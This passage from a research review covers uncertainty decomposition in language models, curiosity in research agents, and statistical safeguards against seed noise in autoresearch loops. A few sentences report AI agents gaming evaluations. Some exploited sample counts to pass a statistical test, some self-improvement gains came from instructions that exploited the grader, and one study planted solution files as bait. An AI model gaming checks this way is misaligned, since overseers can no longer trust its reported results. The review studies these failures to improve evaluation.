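3. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activity, to predict which of the two labels applied without consulting the larger model.

The table shows how often the probe correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of tokens, one from each group. A score of 0.5 is chance. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia, so the other rows test whether what it learned generalizes beyond Wikipedia articles.

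| Text | Larger model with 30 billion parameters | Larger model with 65 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Program code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits on all these tokens. Within that range, the exact entropy was almost useless, with a score of 0.54 on Wikipedia. The small model's internal activity therefore contains information about the source of its uncertainty that the entropy doesn't capture.

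The test was easier than real use, though, because it left out tokens that the larger model predicted with moderate confidence. Including them lowered the probe's accuracy in the comparison with the 65-billion-parameter model from about 85% to about 75%. The test sets also held equal numbers of tokens that the larger model predicted confidently and tokens that it did not. If the larger model were confident on only 100 of 1,000 tokens where the small model was uncertain, a probe that was right 75% of the time on both kinds would correctly flag 75 of those 100 and wrongly flag 225 of the other 900, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

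The method also treats uncertainty as "reducible" only if a larger model already knows the answer. If neither model knows it, the method counts the uncertainty as noise. This is a serious limitation because the relevant questions for a research agent are mostly ones that no existing model can answer. RHO-LOSS has the same limitation.

### Looking at someone else's answer

A student who doesn't know the answer to a question can gain by looking at a classmate's paper, but an expert gains nothing. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a measurement that needs no larger model. They train a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. The reducible variance is

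V(y) = p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to y as the first answer, and p(y|y) is the probability it gives to y as the second answer after seeing y as the first. For the three coins, both tosses in a pair come from the same coin.

| Coin | Probability of heads | After seeing one head | Reducible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 |
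| Always the same unknown way | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

Each toss has a total variance of 1/4, so these figures match the reducible shares calculated earlier. The agent can get them just by predicting pairs of outcomes accurately, without listing the possible biases.

The ratio p(y)/p(y|y) helps distinguish a question with many right answers from one whose answer the model hasn't learned. If experts name primes at random, a model that has learned this gives the answer 7 a probability of 10%, and still gives it 10% after being shown an expert's answer of 7, so the ratio is 1. For the chess tournament, being shown that an expert named a player would raise that player's probability from 10% to 100%, so the ratio is 0.1. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's probabilities for pairs of answers are accurate, the chance that it has given an answer no expert would give is, on average, at most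 1 minus this ratio, which is 0 for the prime and 90% for the chess player.

The team tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label and how far off that prediction was likely to be. In a harder version, the team added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table gives each method's predicted and actual average squared error.

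| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (the better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled, but its disagreement stayed the same. Pair prediction avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on models failing in different ways. In the earlier example of runs that fail when exactly one of two settings is on, an ensemble of logistic regressions shows no disagreement. A pair model with the same limitation would still learn to copy the first result, because two runs at the same settings always end the same way. This gives a reducible variance of 1/4, which is all of the variance.

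In a second test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make random true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". It saw early digits more often than later ones, so it knew some digits and had to guess others. Filtering its statements by the ratio left fewer false ones than filtering by their probability or by semantic clustering. But the model's probabilities for pairs of sentences were sometimes inaccurate. The ratio should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it was 10,000 or more.

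The main difficulty is getting the data, because ordinary text seldom contains two independent answers to the same question. A research agent can produce such pairs itself by running each experiment twice. As with the ceiling from exact repeats, anything unrecorded that changes between the two runs would still count as noise.

### Suggesting an answer in the prompt

An ordinary language model has not been trained on pairs, but an agent can imitate the method by putting an answer in the prompt and checking whether the model's prediction changes. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this with single tokens. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they gave the model a copy of the text ending in that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. If any of these hints made the model much more certain, they treated its uncertainty as reducible.

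They first checked that a model could learn to behave this way by training a small one on made-up questions, some with a fixed answer and some with a new random answer every time. The model copied an answer given in the prompt, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, and ignored it when the answers were random.

On real text, the method worked less well than the probes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. It scored 0.56 without a marker between the two copies. It failed on Pythia, another family of models, scoring 0.53 to 0.54.

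Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea to whole answers in 2024. In their method, iterated prompting, they ask the model a question, add its answer to the prompt as one possible answer, and ask again. A model that had learned the true distribution of answers would give a second answer that did not depend on the first, so they score a question by the mutual information between successive answers. Seeing 7 suggested as a prime gives the model no reason to favour 7 next time, so the score is zero. If the model instead repeats whichever chess player the prompt mentions, the score can reach the full 3.3 bits. The method was most useful when the test mixed questions that had one right answer with questions that had many.

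Both methods measure how easily a prompt can influence the model, which is only an indirect sign of ignorance. They would overestimate ignorance in a model that has learned to agree with users and underestimate it in one that has learned to resist suggestions. Neither method detects ignorance in a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, with or without the hint.

More recent work has tried to separate the sources of uncertainty with less computation or in more detail. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads several responses and judges whether the question was unclear, the first model lacked information, or both. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds the randomness of sampling as a third source. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about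 a question's ambiguity made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors on every model and dataset tested, but its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

The standard formula is still hard to apply directly. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), there is no practical way to estimate the mutual information between a prediction and the parameters of a model this large, so the paper uses a variance-based approximation. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses small models to estimate a large model's reducible uncertainty, the reverse of what Ahdritz and colleagues did.

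### Are agents curious or only varied?

Even if a language model contains information about what it could learn, an agent built on it might not use that information. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents don't. A deployed language model is a fixed function that maps input text to probabilities for the next token. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many candidates or searching a tree of ideas produces more varied actions, but none of these changes what the model predicts about the world or directs the agent to where those predictions would improve.

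They illustrate this with an agent that studies a new material. One version generates a varied list of hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious version predicts how each experiment would turn out under each hypothesis, runs the one that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next. Both may keep records, but only the curious version chooses experiments based on what it expects to learn.

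Amayuelas and colleagues set out four requirements for curiosity, each with a test that researchers can apply without looking inside the system.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent forecasts the result of an action before taking it, and researchers score the forecast |
| Update from interaction | The agent's error on new outcomes falls after it sees a set of observations, and falls more than for an agent that has not seen them |
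| Act to learn | Among actions of similar value for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when researchers remove its curiosity signal |
| Retain the improvement | Forecasts stay accurate when researchers clear the context but keep the agent's stored records, and get worse when they clear both |

A fifth requirement, that the agent choose for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended research and has no test yet.

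The second test would identify pure noise, because an agent's error on new random seeds would not fall no matter how many it had seen. In the third test, if the less informative action is also the more predictable one, an agent that simply prefers unpredictable results could pass. To rule this out, researchers would have to include an action whose results are unpredictable but uninformative.

Amayuelas and colleagues also object to so-called curiosity methods that reward a language model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. An agent could earn that reward by rewording the same hypothesis in a more unusual way, without learning anything about its experiments.

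Their main claim is stronger than their own standard allows. They write that when a system's workings are hidden, researchers should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they don't report running the four tests on any agent. They also count some existing systems as partly or fully curious. AutoDiscovery is one, because expected changes in belief guide its search. BED-LLM also seems to meet the third requirement, because it asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In both systems, ordinary software around the language model makes the choice.

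Older evidence suggests that language models do not explore reliably by themselves. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Only one configuration, which used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, explored satisfactorily.

### Learning within the context window

The main reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a language model learns during an experiment, even though its weights stay fixed. Its predictions can become more accurate as results accumulate in its context window, the text it can take into account. Some researchers describe this as an implicit form of Bayesian updating. If a model gives heads a 50% chance before seeing any tosses of a coin and a 90% chance after seeing 18 heads in 20, it has learned about the coin for the purpose of predicting the next toss.

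Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, and grant that such learning can meet their first two requirements. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. The second problem seems easier to fix, because an agent that writes its findings to a file and rereads them later could pass the fourth test, and their framework allows such records.

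Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show how to supply the missing choice of actions. They train a sequence model to predict the results of experiments from earlier results in its context, then freeze it. A second network, the policy, learns to choose experiments using rewards calculated from the frozen model's predictions. They compare three rewards:

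- The surprise reward is −log p(y), which is high when the model gave the result a low probability.
- The repeat reward is log p(y|y) − log p(y). It measures how much more probable the model would find the same result if the agent ran the same experiment again.
- The future reward measures how much worse the model would have predicted all the later results if this one had been hidden from it.

The repeat reward makes the same comparison as Johnson and colleagues' ratio, on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the average rewards, in bits, for the first toss of each coin, assuming the model predicts perfectly.

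| Coin | Surprise | Repeat | Future, one later toss | Future, ten later tosses | Information gained about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Always the same unknown way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entropy formula implies that the average surprise reward equals the information gain plus the noise. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the average repeat reward is at least the information gain. They also prove that the average future reward is at most the information gain and approaches it as the number of later results grows.

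The results for the repeat and future rewards hold only if each outcome depends on the chosen experiment and the unknown process, not on what happened just before. Training runs that each start afresh meet this condition. Many other environments don't, and for those the paper proves that no reward calculated from finitely many of the model's predictions always equals the information gain on average. For example, each frame of slowly drifting static helps to predict the next, so the future reward counts it as useful even if the agent already knows exactly how the static drifts.

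The team tested the rewards in three settings. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown surface, and readings were much noisier in some regions than in others. The policy trained on surprise went to the noisy regions and learned less than one that measured at random. Policies trained on the repeat and future rewards did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate.

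The other two settings were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game of combining stones and potions. Without noise, the surprise reward did well in both. The team then made one colour of peg, or one type of stone, produce random results. The noisy item changed from game to game, so the policy had to work out which one it was. With this noise, the surprise reward again did worse than random choice. The other two rewards still did well in Mastermind, and the future reward did best in the stones game.

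This is good evidence that learning in context can guide a curious agent and keep it away from noise. But the models were purpose-built and had trained on thousands of similar problems. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general-purpose models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, and that a model trained on randomly chosen experiments may predict worse once a policy starts choosing informative ones.

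### When a progress reward fails

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, used an ordinary language model, Phi-3-mini, in a text game about growing things. Water turns a seed into a plant, one plant feeds a small herbivore, and a large herbivore needs two. The system repeats a cycle:

1. A small neural network, the experimenter, acts in the game and collects results.
2. The language model proposes theories in plain English that might explain them.
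3. A second copy of the model predicts the results with the theories in its prompt. The system keeps a new theory if it improves the predictions, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't.
4. The experimenter learns from a curiosity reward based on those predictions.

The table compares three curiosity rewards with random actions. A score of 0 means the theories were no better than having none, and 1 would mean perfect predictions throughout.

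| Experimenter's reward | Moving around | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress, averaged within six kinds of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Progress on each single event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The simplest progress reward did worse than random actions on everything except moving around. The experimenter using this reward spent most of its time walking, so the language model got little data about anything else and wrote theories mostly about walking.

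The reward was the absolute change in the log-probability of a single event when the theories changed. Levy and colleagues say that measuring progress this way often gives noisy estimates. Taking the absolute value probably made this worse, because random increases and decreases no longer cancel. Averaging over events of the same kind helped, but the researchers had to define the six kinds by hand.

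Raw prediction error did well partly because of how the game describes events. The sentence for feeding two plants to a large herbivore is longer and harder to predict than one about walking, so the most useful events also had the largest errors. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in more complex environments. The game also had no noisy TV, where a progress reward should have the advantage. The result shows that a badly measured progress reward can be worse than none, but it gives little reason to use prediction error in a noisy laboratory.

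### Agents that see the answer and ignore it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow up useful information they weren't looking for. In two benchmarks, they put a file called "solution.sh", containing a complete solution, in the agent's working folder. In a third, they added a command to the help text with a note that it returned the full solution to the task. The table gives the range across three models.

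| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The note about the command appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's AppWorld attempts, but the model used the command in only 0.5%. It solved about 40% of the original tasks, so it often failed without help.

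More reasoning helped in some settings. On Terminal-Bench, the share of attempts in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution rose from 11% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot, but on AppWorld the share stayed near zero. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at fixing bugs and less likely to look at a solution they had seen. Telling agents to explore first raised success rates even on the original tasks, which suggests that exploring is useful even when nobody has left a solution to find.

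Agents may have ignored the solutions because using them looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case in which an agent avoided the solution as a possible trap. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the user's instructions instead, agents used it much more. Neither check settles the matter, because training against cheating could make a model ignore leaked answers without mentioning them, and putting a solution in the instructions implies the user's permission to use it. An unexplained result in an experiment log would be a fairer test.

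For a research agent, this is the opposite of the noisy TV problem. Such agents might waste little effort on noise, but they could also miss the one odd result that showed why a network was failing. The team tried three kinds of further training to correct this, and none made the agents more likely to use what they found. Models stronger than the three tested are now available, and the benefit from extra reasoning suggests they may do better on some tasks.

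### Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions

The most direct test would give language-model agents a limited budget and a mix of questions, some answerable by experiment and some deliberately made unanswerable. It would measure how much of the budget the agents used on the unanswerable questions and how often they gave up too early on the answerable ones. No such experiment seems to have been published. Elmoznino and colleagues' study used noisy games with the right structure, but it tested small policies trained for those games.

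The closest test of language models uses web-style searches instead of experiments. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response to these was to decline to answer or point out the problem.

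| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correctly declined unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response (in equivalent tokens) | 382 | 765 |

Searching helped models with answerable questions but made them more likely to invent answers to unanswerable ones. o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at recognising unanswerable ones. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response and barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

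These models date from 2024 and 2025. They received each question separately, so they never had to choose between questions. Unanswerable questions of this kind are also easier to recognize than noisy experiments. A careful reader can see that nobody knows who will win a future World Cup, but the seed question looks like any other until the results come in.

Xie and colleagues found that models declined unanswerable questions much more often when the search results contained evidence that no answer existed. A research agent might benefit similarly from a record of its failed attempts, if the record included what each attempt could have detected.

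## Can research agents tell a real improvement from a lucky run?

Many research agents now work in a loop. The agent changes the code that trains a model, runs the training, and keeps the change if the score rises. If not, it restores the old code and tries something else. The best-known version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Other teams have adapted it to robot navigation and economic forecasting.

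In this loop, an agent usually keeps a change based only on a higher score. Seed noise can also raise the score, so the agent may keep changes that do nothing.

### How the loop collects luck

Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a training recipe, none of which makes any difference. Scores from single runs are normally distributed around the same true score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will score 1.87 points above the true score. The best of 4 would score 1.03 points above it, and the best of 100 would score 2.51 points above it. If the agent reruns the winner with a new seed, the new run will show no advantage on average.

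An agent that tests the variants one after another has the same problem. If it keeps each variant that beats the best score so far, it will keep two or three of the 20 on average, and its log will look like steady progress.

A lucky record can also make an agent discard real improvements. If the record is 1.87 points too high, a variant that is truly 0.5 points better than the method that set it beats the record only when the variant's own score is at least 1.37 points too high, which happens about 9% of the time.

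The choice of test questions is another source of luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. They measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

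In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents had run out of good ideas. They used 100 "skills", which are instructions that a language model had written for an agent doing command-line tasks, and ran each skill 16 times on each of ten tasks. There were improvements to find: after a correction for luck, choosing the best skill for each task raised the success rate by about 3 points more than it would have if all the skills were equally good. But in a second pool of 100 skills, a single run identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Language models that read the agent's whole record of work did no better.

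The errors accumulated over full searches. Two popular methods recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points on their own test tasks. When Zeng and colleagues ran every intermediate version eight more times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

### A speedrun with 18 models

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, is the most detailed public comparison of how agents deal with seed noise. It covers 153 runs by 18 models at a "speedrun", in which the aim is to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record is 2,600. Each agent had eight powerful GPUs and no internet access, and some worked for more than a week.

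To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not choose. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that luck alone would clear about once in 1,000 claims. This implies that single runs vary by about 0.0013. The rule fixed the seeds and the number of runs because some agents in earlier trials had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

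This rule protected the official records, but the agents still had to decide which results from their many smaller experiments to believe. Their instructions gave an estimate of the noise that was a little too large, either deliberately or by accident. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on this estimate.

In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that the loss varies much less between repeats on the same seed than between different seeds, a fact Prime Intellect had left out on purpose. Repeats on the same seed still differ slightly because GPU calculations are not exactly reproducible. An agent can therefore detect smaller differences between two recipes with the same amount of compute by comparing them on a shared seed. Several agents rebuilt their testing around this method. It works only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe tends to be lucky for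 the other, which is more likely for a small adjustment than for a complete redesign.

The weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one run on one seed. They also treated failures caused by their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. Testing each idea on only one seed would rule out many good ideas, because the better of two methods often scores worse on a single run.

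Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also treated a negative result as applying only to the recipe they had tested. After other parts of the recipe had changed, Claude Opus 5 revisited a setting it had already tuned and got a new record. Claude Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

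The runs that measured the noise are concentrated near the top of the results, but this is only a correlation. A stronger model may be better at both statistics and everything else. Prime Intellect did not run an experiment in which some agents had to measure the noise and others could not, so the results don't show how much the measurement itself helped. But almost all the models found similar ideas, so how they handled experiments plausibly explains much of the gap.

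The ranking also has a selection problem, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, continued the most promising after about 24 hours, and listed the best result. Two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart at 24 hours, which is more than Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point. Fable 5 finished at 2,726 steps and Opus 5 at 2,920, but Fable 5 ran about three times as long. The final results of Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 were within 15 steps of each other, so their order means little. Fable 5's 224-step lead over GPT-5.5 at 24 hours is much harder to attribute to luck.

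### Predicting which change will help

An agent could skip many of these runs if it could tell in advance which changes were likely to work. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, July 2026) tested this with the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of changes improved the score, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% improved it, by 0.3% on average.

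Ji and Ding collected 366 pairs of changes from 39 tasks. A language model read a description of each change and the reasons it might work, then predicted which change in the pair was better. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same code and only one improved the score. In the other 70, both improved it, and the right answer was the change with the larger gain. The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its verdict counted only if both answers agreed.

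| Stage of the search | Information about earlier attempts | Pairs with a verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few successes so far | None | 76% | 82.8% |
| Three or more successes | None | 85% | 56.9% |
| Three or more successes | Everything tried so far | 80% | 70.8% |
| Three or more successes | Similar attempts only | 77% | 83.5% |

Without a memory, the model became less accurate as successes accumulated, but it gave a verdict more often. A short list of similar past attempts, each marked as a success or failure, restored its accuracy. Adding the recorded reasons for failures lowered accuracy to 80.6%.

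The memory did more than steer the model away from past failures. A rule that always chose the change least like earlier failures got only 47.8% of late pairs right. In one search, lowering a setting called weight decay failed, but raising it worked three times in a row. An agent that avoided everything similar to the failure would have missed those gains.

The method also helped in complete searches of 100 experiments, with five searches per method. On a small language model, the ordinary loop improved the score by 7.1%. Choosing among five proposals before each run raised the improvement to 8.4%, and adding the memory raised it to 10.7%. The budget counted only training runs, not the roughly 20 extra judgements per experiment.

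### Could noise in the labels explain the fall?

Ji and Ding counted a change as having worked if it improved the score at all. When the average gain is 0.3%, some of those improvements are probably luck. The logged results are close to what we would see if late changes had no effect and the measured differences scattered around zero with a standard deviation of a little under 0.4%. About half of the changes would still appear to work, and those would show an average gain of 0.3%.

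Wrong labels would make a good judge look bad. If a judge is really right 82.8% of the time and a share e of the labels is reversed at random, its measured accuracy is

0.828(1 − e) + 0.172e

For measured accuracy to fall from 82.8% to 56.9%, the share of wrong labels, e, would have to be about 39%. A perfect judge would then agree with only 61% of the labels, but the judge with a memory agreed with 83.5%. So at most 16.5% of the labels it was scored on can be wrong, unless its memory helped it predict the luck. An error rate of 16.5% would lower measured accuracy from 82.8% to about 72%. Label noise could therefore explain at most 11 of the 26 points, and probably less, because this estimate assumes that the judge with a memory made no mistakes.

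This estimate has some weaknesses. The two judges gave verdicts on somewhat different pairs, but on the late pairs that both decided, the memory still raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.5%. Similar changes tested on the same seed might also share their luck, and a record of past attempts would then help predict that luck. Ji and Ding also point out that late decisions may simply be harder. Rerunning a sample of the late changes on several new seeds would show how many of the labels were right.

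### How many runs does a small gain need?

The most direct safeguard is to repeat the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, an agent needs about

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation of single runs. For the training method that is 0.5 points better, with σ = 1, N is 63. The agent would need 126 runs, more than its whole budget of 100. For a difference of 0.25 points it would need about 500.

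Running both versions on the same seeds can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 13 runs of each version are enough.

Comparing two methods of self-improvement takes more work than comparing two fixed programs, because each search with the same method also produces a different program. Zeng and colleagues add this variation to σ². They found that the reported lead of a new method over its strongest competitor is typically 3.4 points, and that confirming such a lead takes 5 to 23 complete searches per method, depending on the benchmark. Of the 171 published results they examined, only 6 were averages over more than one search.

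An agent's total score can stay stable even when its results on individual tasks are noisy. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three identical runs of a robot agent solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The team calculated that running 33 tasks once would reliably detect only gains of 25 points or more. Running them three times would lower that threshold to 14 points.

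To save money, an agent can run each idea once and repeat only the promising ones. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for robot navigation, running two more seeds for ideas that did well on the first. This approach drops good ideas whose first run was unlucky. It also inflates the scores of the ideas it keeps, because the lucky first run stays in the average. If a useless change beats a known baseline on its first run, that run's score is 0.8 standard deviations too high on average, and a third of that excess remains after averaging in two new runs. An agent can avoid this inflation by leaving the first run out of the average.

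### Thresholds based on measured noise

An agent can also require each gain to exceed the noise by a fixed margin. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this into a loop that develops control programs for spacecraft:

1. The system runs the baseline on several seeds and measures the standard deviation of the score.
2. The agent searches using single runs.
3. The system reruns the best configurations on new seeds.
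4. It accepts a configuration only if its new average beats the baseline's average by at least two standard deviations and every run meets the safety limits.
5. It then undoes the agent's changes one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

In a test where a spacecraft had to approach a target, the accepted configuration beat the baseline by about 15 standard deviations. Five of the agent's changes mattered individually. The other four seemed useless when tested individually, but removing all four together made the result worse, so the system kept them.

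A gain that large is easy to recognise. But the same rule would reject the method that is half a standard deviation better. More repeats would only make the rejection more certain, because the threshold stays the same as the averages become more precise. Small gains like this can add up, and Prime Intellect lists discarding them as one of the weaker models' mistakes.

The noise estimate is uncertain too. With three baseline runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. With ten runs, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

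Whether one run is enough to identify a real improvement depends on the size of the effect. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured seed noise in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. Halving the depth setting improved the score by about nine times the noise, and halving the batch size improved it by about three times the noise, so a single run would usually reveal either effect. For smaller effects, the paper cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a check with one seed would mistake about one in seven useless changes for improvements.

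Thresholds stop agents from accepting useless changes. In *PACE* (2026), loops that kept every apparent improvement accepted 13 to 21 changes per search, of which 72% to 100% were false. Loops that used any one of three statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per search.

An agent that accepts fewer changes doesn't necessarily end up with a better system. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried beat the ordinary loop over whole searches. On one classification task, a standard significance test with 16 questions lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement because it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

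A threshold is also more useful if the agent sets it in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' system, before training starts, the agent must write down what result would count against its hypothesis, and it can't edit this afterwards. One change improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agent had set a minimum of 3, so it recorded its hypothesis as falsified.

### Keeping some data for the end

Repeating a run on the same test questions doesn't remove the luck that comes from the questions. To remove that, the agent needs data that played no part in the search. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had agents look for better ways to combine experts' forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin then added the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each final method once. The table shows errors relative to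 those of a simple average of the forecasts, so figures below 1 are better than the average.

| Search | Experiments | Data used in the search | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods looked less impressive on the new data. The third, which had looked better than the first on the search data, did worse than the simple average. The new data covered only 36 quarters, too few for the other two methods' improvements to be statistically significant. Shin also warns that the language model's training data may have included information about those years.

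Holding data back takes relatively few resources. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions added a tenth to the resources used by the search and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

Fresh data doesn't help if the scoring is faulty. Zeng and colleagues examined some of the largest gains in the field and found that many came from a single instruction that exploited the test, such as one to answer in the only format the grader accepted. After they repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A gain that comes from exploiting the test would pass every check for luck, because it appears on every seed and on every new question scored the same way.

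### Using the same benchmark many times

An agent that checks its progress after every experiment will soon run out of fresh data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary corrections for multiple tests are not enough when an agent reuses the same data. Those corrections account for the number of tests, as in the earlier example of false positives among 500 hypotheses. But the agent also bases its later proposals on earlier scores, so it gradually adapts to the particular questions in the benchmark.

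Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any, and keeps the scores hidden. The benchmark can then influence the agent only through the list of past decisions. Since the number of possible lists is finite, the method can divide an overall error limit among all the comparisons that any of them could lead to. With K candidates per round, the limit for one comparison in round t, after p accepted changes, is

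δ = α w v / [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the overall limit, such as 5%, and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could be spread over the earlier rounds. The weights w = 1/[t(t+1)] and v = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] keep the total below α.

The drawback is that improvements must be larger in later rounds for the method to detect them reliably. Suppose there are eight candidates per round and 2,000 test tasks, and each candidate gives a different result from the current system on 10% of the tasks. Under the paper's formula, the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6 points by round 100, after three accepted changes. The agent would need 10,000 tasks to reliably detect a 2.7-point improvement at that stage.

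Sun and colleagues compared rules for accepting changes to a program that classifies types of forest. In each search, a language model spent 200 rounds improving the program. The table shows the results of 30 searches per rule with 2,000 test examples. They used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether a change was a false improvement.

| Rule | Changes accepted per search | False changes in 30 searches | Final improvement |
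|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if its score is higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

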